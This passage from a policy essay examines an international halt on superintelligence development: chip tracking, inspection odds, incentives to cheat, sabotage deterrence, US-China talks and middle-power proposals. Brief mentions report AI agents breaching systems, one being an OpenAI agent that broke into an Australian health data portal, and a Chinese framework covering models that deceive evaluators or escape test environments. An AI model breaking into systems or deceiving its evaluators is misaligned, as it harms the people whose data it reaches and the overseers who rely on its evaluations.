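That reply depends heavily on the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. A much smaller chance of extinction could still justify a halt, but only if the halt removed much of the danger and states didn't secretly break it.

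Others fear the powers that governments would need. Officials who track chips, approve computing and monitor researchers could use the same powers against political opponents, and two governments would control the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They propose limiting abuse through narrow powers, transparency and shared control. But their argument compares a halt only with the present race. Licensing would also restrain companies, without giving officials control over research. The choice between a halt and licensing therefore depends on whether any regulator could recognise a safe superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt.

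Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger before halting development, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as new training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

That problem may already affect their draft. They wrote it for the models of mid-2025, which they thought could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and it lets people keep running existing models. A halt signed now would let people keep running models like those behind the Hugging Face breach, unless it also restricted how they could use them.

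Some critics might want a shorter pause, perhaps with AI used to speed up alignment research. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. They also doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the hardest problems and safe enough to trust with them.

The draft could even be too lenient. It lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke the treaty might be able to train a dangerous model quickly. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to do this, but people would also lose today's AI services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, which is safe only if other states can detect a violation and stop it before the training run finishes.

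## How compliance could be checked

To check a limit on AI development, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether prohibited research continues elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could keep track of chips sold abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre must be for inspectors to be unlikely to find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers ways to check limits on the research itself. The table draws mainly on these three papers.

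| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, sales and export records | Who received each chip | Export records in use; full tracking from the factory proposed |
| Timed signals between a chip and known servers | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype |
| Orders to hand in particular chips | That the chips are still nearby | Proposed |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Satellite images in use by researchers |
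| Inspections in person or by video | Which chips are at a site | In use in other fields; visits also in use for export controls |
| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | Whether the developer's records are true | Proposed |
| Devices that record a cluster's data traffic | What work the cluster did | Proposed |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Whether they know of secret work | In use for chemical weapons, proposed for AI |
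| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects and smuggled chips | In use for financial offences, proposed for AI |

### How large a cluster inspectors must find

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in a common training format. A training run of *C* operations on *N* of these chips takes

*C* / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. The next table gives the times for other clusters. Its power figures are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

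| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 500 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days | Unusually large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Very hard to hide |

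(Scher and colleagues estimated two years for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ because they assumed faster, less precise arithmetic.)

The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In a year, a violator could reach 10²⁴ with about 80 chips, 10²⁶ with 8,000, and 10²⁷ with 80,000, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to find varies a thousandfold depending on the cap. Governments could enforce a cap of 10²⁶ largely by looking for big data centres, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require them to account for nearly every chip. If they lower the cap as algorithms improve, they will have to find even smaller clusters.

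Inspectors also have little time. If owners must renew a register every 90 days, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete three forbidden runs of 10²⁴ operations between updates.

If inspectors check once a month and each check has a 20% chance of finding a violation, about 26% of violations (0.8⁶) will remain undetected after six months. That might be good enough for a cluster of 100 chips, which needs more than nine months to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a training run that takes 29 days would face only one check, so 80% of such runs would finish undetected. To catch 95% of them with four weekly checks, each check would need a 53% chance of finding the violation.

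This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. In practice, whatever hides a site from one check may also hide it from the next. If half the sites have a 40% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none, the average is still 20%, but 52% of all sites would still be undiscovered after six months. Using different methods therefore helps more than repeating the same one.

### Finding the chips

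New chips are easier to track than chips already sold. So few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could record each one from production to installation, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments could halt production if tracking failed. For chips already sold, they cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. But Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. With more work, researchers could probably trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered, but a million would be enough for a thousand clusters, each able to perform 10²⁴ operations in a month.

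Sales and export records show where a chip was supposed to go. An auditor can check a random sample of chips by comparing their licences, shipping papers and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers. A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia says that known diversion is negligible compared with the computing power China already has, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That may be a fair defence of an export control meant to slow a country down, but smugglers sometimes move 10,000 chips at once, and a shipment of that size could reach 10²⁴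 operations in three days.

A location check can show that a chip is near a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

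Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. But the method works only once a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping. A capable adversary might also interfere with the timing or the servers.

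The US Congress may soon require location checks on advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track these chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply.

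The Act would make it possible to locate chips but not to switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would make each chip verify a licence before connecting. Neither bill would be enough for a treaty with China, because China would have to build similar functions into its own chips and each country would have to trust the other's keys and servers.

**Returning chips.** Inspectors could choose chips at random by serial number and order their owner to send them to a nearby embassy within 24–48 hours. If 10% of the owner's chips are missing, a request for 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors would need to request about 300 for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake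 chips.

**Satellites and electricity.** A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into 2,000 m² but usually needs an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have any cooling towers, so such a site stands out in satellite images. Smaller data centres are hard to tell apart from other buildings, both in satellite images and in electricity records. According to a 2023 estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of those above 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false leads to follow.

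Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can mostly find clusters of 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, investigators can't rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The first finding rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. The eight treaty proposals in their review focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

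### What the chips are doing

An inspector who visits a data centre can count chips and compare serial numbers, but this check can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, alleging that the scheme used dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper, but someone could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. To make this harder, auditors can ask staff to do something unexpected during the call.

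After confirming that the chips are real, inspectors would still need to check what the chips have computed. They could keep accounts of computing power, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. In 30 days, 1,000 of the chips described above can perform about 10²⁴ operations. If the developer's records cover only 7 × 10²³, the developer must explain the other 3 × 10²³. The chips may have been idle, which a power meter could confirm, or they may have done work that the developer left out of the records.

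Developers could also falsify the records. One proposed safeguard would require them to save copies of a model at regular intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that inspectors can tell if a copy is later changed. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 10% of the intervals, checking 29 intervals gives inspectors a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. But repeating the same training can produce slightly different numbers even when the developer has been honest, so inspectors would need to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

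Rerunning can't reveal work the developer never declared, so inspectors would also need an independent record of what the cluster did. The chips could produce this record, but then the inspecting country would have to trust their manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on any processor that both countries must trust. The recording would supply evidence, but someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

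*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and information from staff, so a violator would have to defeat several methods at once.

Opinions differ on how soon such a system could work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspections "currently deployable" but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites other researchers who consider the strictest AI audits, which include hardware tests and continuous checks for deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much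 as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

Some outside checks will start sooner in the United States. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Auditors could gain useful experience this way, but a rival government would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by the company being audited.

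### Research that needs few chips

Even perfect monitoring of large clusters would miss much of the research that improves AI. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Researchers would still need larger clusters to test whether their ideas worked at scale, which would make their work easier to detect.

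Scher lists 28 measures for preventing or detecting prohibited research:

- **Secret projects:** eight measures, including whistleblowing, intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants.
- **Declared organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic:** twelve measures, including resident auditors, automated code review and advance registration of research plans.
- **Declared chips:** five measures, including checks for new training methods and for requests that ask a model to do prohibited research.
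- **Spread of dangerous technology:** three measures to stop people developing or sharing models, algorithms and data that could help with prohibited research.

Scher ranks the measures informally within each group and comments on their strengths and weaknesses, but the paper gives no numerical estimates of cost, intrusion or reliability. The table summarises what the comments imply for six of the measures.

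| Measure | Cost and readiness | Intrusion | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | Easy to start | Minimal | Among the best ways to find secret projects |
| Compliance statements signed by several employees | Cheap and easy to start | Low | Ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Records handed over on request | Easier than placing auditors | Moderate | Weaker evidence than auditors provide |
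| Full-time resident auditors | US nuclear plants have had them since 1978 | High | Stronger evidence than records |
| Automated code review | Needs adaptation of existing tools | Low if inspectors see only violations | Depends on complete coverage and an AI reviewer that developers can't fool |
| Monitoring of requests to models | Companies already screen for other misuse | Potentially high | Covers only known chips, and users may disguise requests |

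Scher would prioritise whistleblowing and intelligence gathering for finding secret projects, and automated checks for declared organisations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would offer the same share of fines for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also keep reports confidential and forbid employers from dismissing people who make them. An employee of a secret government project might need more, such as asylum for the whole family.

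Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent mistreatment. Interviews are easy to introduce, but people can lie, and scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

All these methods depend on people who know about the project. Suppose each staff member independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87% with 200 staff, but only 18% with 20. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project could need fewer people, which would make it harder to find this way. Scher calls hidden data centres the most difficult challenge, because once AI can do the research, a violator will need only computing power.

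A ban could still slow research even if it didn't catch every violator. Few people are able to advance the frontier, and most of them would probably obey the law. Investors would also withdraw. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

### Checking without revealing secrets

Access that reveals violations can also reveal trade and military secrets. Daley explains that an inspector may learn what else a cluster is used for, how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and where its bottlenecks are. Even regular reports of summary figures may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images and hiring data to estimate when the laboratory will finish a new model.

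Monitoring researchers' computers carries the same risk of political abuse as the other powers a halt would require. A treaty could reduce this risk by having automated systems report only suspected violations, but someone would have to verify what those systems did with the rest of the data.

Technical methods could let a developer prove a narrow claim without handing over the evidence behind it. For example, the developer might prove that a run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without revealing its customers or the model's weights and training data. Amodo calls this approach "structured transparency" in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Dong, a Chinese researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data.

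A cryptographic proof protects only the information it covers. It can't stop a rival from learning secrets through satellites or spies, or show that a country has declared all its chips. Daley wants designers to measure how much information a whole inspection system leaks when a rival makes repeated requests and combines the answers. Researchers have tested ways to limit disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a full system facing a hostile state.

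Technical experts from rival countries could begin testing such methods before their governments agree on a treaty. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. These methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, according to the paper. Governments have made less progress. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should control major military decisions, but neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

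Better tests can show how likely inspectors are to find a cluster of a given size, but governments must decide how much doubt they can accept. Opponents of a treaty can always describe some way to cheat. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating the system must detect, then let independent teams try to defeat it and publish their conclusions without revealing their methods.

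States could also start with an agreement that is easier to check. In Daley's example, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. They would still have to search for undeclared runs, but missing one would leave them with less warning, whereas under a halt it could let a rival build the forbidden system.

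## Whether states would join, comply and stay

A government that has accepted limits on AI can compare what it would gain by secretly breaking them with what it would lose if it got caught. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the loss if caught and *d* the chance of detection. If compliance is worth 0, the government does better by cheating when

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

A state complies only if the chance of detection, *d*, is above *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is its gain from cheating undetected and *L* is its loss if caught. With *G* = 100 and *L* = 50, the chance of detection must exceed two thirds. The expected value of cheating is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 when that chance is 60%, and falls to 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 when it is 70%.

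The formula assumes that a state gains nothing if it gets caught. But a state caught after it has trained and copied a forbidden model may keep much of the benefit. If it keeps half, cheating is worth 50 − 50 = 0 even when detection is certain. Any lower chance of detection makes cheating worthwhile, so detecting it this late can be almost as bad as not detecting it at all.

### What changes the terms

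Other states can make cheating less attractive by raising *L* or lowering *G*. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Effect | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | *G* = 100, *L* = 50 | 67% |
| Sanctions that are certain to follow | *L* rises to 150 | 40% |
| The same sanctions, with a 50% chance of following | *L* rises to 100 | 50% |
| Chip export controls | *G* falls to 60 | 55% |
| Shared benefits that a cheat would lose | *L* rises to 80 | 56% |
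| A credible threat to destroy the data centre | *L* rises to 100 | 50% |

The United States and China can both retaliate against sanctions. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments agreed to a truce. A state that expects its rivals to back down like this will take the threat of sanctions less seriously.

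Export controls, by contrast, reduce what a state could gain by cheating, because it has fewer chips to cheat with. But a state that can't buy the best chips has less to lose by breaking a treaty. The United States could instead sell chips to China only if China complied with the treaty. Suppose this raised *G* from 60 back to 100, and the threat of losing the supply raised *L* from 50 to 90. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would then be 53%, only slightly better than the 55% needed under export controls alone.

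The Trump administration is not offering such a bargain. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks with China, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in foreign data centres. The best Nvidia chip China can still buy under licence is the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

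Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking. If so, the United States has time to use chips as leverage, but the leverage will shrink. Dodge and Hochberg, who favour export controls over a treaty, cite estimates that the West's hold on the AI supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats against data centres instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that a state would sabotage a rival that was close to a decisive advantage in AI. It could start by spying, then covertly corrupt the rival's training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. Since every major power knows this,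 none should expect to win by racing for superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

Sabotage has a clear advantage over sanctions because it can stop a training run before it produces anything, so a state caught in time gains nothing. It also doesn't require rivals to agree on anything in advance.

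But a state must know when to strike. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem, because satellites can show a data centre but not how close its owner is to a breakthrough. A state could therefore strike too late or attack a harmless project. Suppose it watches ten large sites, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

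Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, were also sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act first, based on a prediction, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Sabotage can also drive a programme into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into the secret uranium enrichment that inspectors later missed.

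Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make deterrence safer by agreeing on how they may escalate, building data centres far from cities and making AI projects more transparent. These precautions are sensible, but rivals would have to negotiate most of them and exchange much the same information that a treaty's inspectors would need. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also permits attacks on data centres as a last resort, so sabotage may be better used to enforce an agreement than to replace one.

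### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed only to talk about AI and to keep humans in charge of some decisions. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved talks on AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that the Chinese side complained about American chip controls, while the American side raised China's possible misuse of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

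In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command, because software could still analyse warnings or suggest targets. Neither side can check what the other does.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but he says it showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Trump visited Beijing in May and told reporters he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). Beijing then confirmed a formal dialogue would follow (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance,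 Beijing confirms*, 2026).

The first session took place in New York in September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Days later, Xi visited Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), Trump wrote before their meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

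The two governments give different accounts of the results of the September summit and of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table's American column draws on the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and on later remarks by Trump and Bessent. The Chinese column draws on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and Global Times' (2026) report on the Shenzhen meeting.

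| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed; next exchange by November | Agreed; next exchange in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries will use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part | No mention of an agreement |
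| Guardrails | The two countries will set some jointly | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks |

Only the first two rows are common ground. The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that AI should not be allowed to launch major military action by itself. China may well agree, since Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control, but that was a general appeal and did not commit China to anything on weapons.

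Trump's "joint guardrails" are even less definite. He announced them on 20 November without explaining what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had already told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters. On the day he met Xi, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his abbreviation for super intelligence), as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he would accept a bargain with China but not rules from an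 international body.

The incident channel is the most useful result so far. However, the September announcements did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country as one possible trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

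Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business includes tariff cuts and a trade truce, so AI may get little of their time.

### Suspicion on both sides

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote before the May summit that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He thinks its priority is to catch up. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, wants Washington to approach any new talks with "clear-eyed expectations". The Los Angeles Times suggests that new talks could repeat a pattern in which China says it is behind and wins concessions. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on cybersecurity.

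Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an agreement while American courts make the United States comply. They also think China wants limits on AI because slowing everyone else helps whoever is behind. They note that in November 2025, less than four months after Premier Li Qiang proposed a global plan for governing AI, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded.

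The difference in legal systems is a serious problem for a treaty. A secret American project would risk exposure by courts, journalists and Congress, while a Chinese one would face far less scrutiny. If the chance of detection were 90% in the United States and 50% in China, and a treaty needed 67% to deter cheating, it would restrain only the Americans. Inspectors would therefore have to raise the chance of detection in China. That is a reason to insist on good verification, but it would justify rejecting any treaty only if good verification were impossible.

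In Geneva, the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI. This fits poorly with the claim that China wants limits on AI, since a government that hoped to slow its rival with a treaty would presumably have encouraged those fears. Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

China has some reason to distrust American motives, since a common limit could preserve the American lead, particularly if Washington kept its chip controls. In 2025 Li warned that monopolies and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). Washington announced its latest chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead.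 Some Chinese commentators instead believe Washington sought talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

It's also unclear how much China would gain by breaking a limit on frontier models. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says China is focused on spreading AI through its economy, while American companies race to build artificial general intelligence. If so, the Chinese government would have less reason to cheat. Remler doubts that China is holding back by choice. He says leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain about having too little computing power at the frontier, and some fear they will never catch up. On his account, China trails because it lacks computing power, and more chips would increase the temptation to cheat.

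Chinese officials seem to take loss of control more seriously than they did in Geneva. The latest AI safety framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao stresses in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to monitor training. The framework is still better evidence of concern than a diplomat's speech, because it sets out what Chinese developers should check.

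These suspicions make chips the hardest subject to avoid. China is unlikely to accept limits that leave American export controls untouched, while many American officials would see any relaxation of those controls as helping China catch up. An agreement that covers only incidents avoids this problem because neither side has to give up its position in the race. McGuire himself thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, though he suspects that the September results were close to the most the two governments can agree on.

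### A small club first

Governments that can't wait for the United States and China could begin with a smaller group. A few states with similar interests can agree faster, and they can make membership attractive by trading more freely with one another. Suppose an outsider gains 5 from freer trade with each member and loses 40 by joining. Six members would offer too little (30), but ten would offer enough (50). A member that controls something scarce, such as chipmaking machines, could be worth far more than the average.

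The United States already leads a group that could exert this kind of pressure. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners in its Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that advanced chips depend on. But the group exists to secure the supply chain, not to set safety standards, and Beijing would probably see any safety rules the group adopted as another form of containment.

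Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. Their plan addresses the most dangerous race directly, but it requires everyone else to trust the two countries running it. After his May visit to Beijing, Trump said Xi had told him "the two countries are fighting for it" while others were far behind (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*).

China has proposed a wider body of its own. At the APEC summit in late 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In September China's foreign ministry also called for the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue ‘important pathway’ for global governance*. These proposals win support from countries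 that want access to the technology, and they require little of China as long as they contain no limits or inspections.

### What the middle powers want

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They made three requests, according to the text released by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
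- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders ask for mandatory tests but don't say who would require them, and they commit only to exploring an institution. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI. Halting development would not by itself resolve that concern.

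The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The call remained open to others. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). France was not on the first list either. None of the eight leading developers is based in a country that signed.

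The signatories still have some leverage. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, and the Dutch government can block exports of ASML's lithography machines. The Dutch government already restricts their sale to China, partly because of American pressure. Blocking exports to the United States would be far harder, because the Netherlands relies on American protection.

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, made a strong case against leaving the rules to the United States and China. It called their incident channel a "private room" that does nothing for verification or for other countries. It warned that the two governments would decide by themselves what counts as an incident or a dangerous capability, then present the definitions to everyone else, and it argued that India should help write them first. Australia's experience supports this argument. Its government said an OpenAI agent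 had breached a public health data portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia.

A forum that includes every country would be slower, and the United States and China, which have the most to disclose, might share less with it. Their bilateral channel could still use definitions that other countries had helped to write, and pass on reports that affected those countries. This would give middle powers some protection without requiring the two countries to share their most sensitive information with every UN member.

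### What the United Nations can do

The UN's main source of technical advice is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Every year they assess the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they are not allowed to prescribe policy or consider military uses. The panel can help governments agree on how large a danger is, but it has no power to inspect data centres or give orders to companies.

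On the day the leaders published their call, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face breach. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech to world leaders. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed these appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but wanted every country to require licences and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, which countries could do without waiting for the UN.

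At the same meeting, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The General Assembly could create a standards body over American or Chinese objections, but it couldn't make either country admit inspectors. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but both countries can veto them. A UN institution could therefore help willing states set standards and check one another long before it had any power over the United States or China.

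### Public support and ratification

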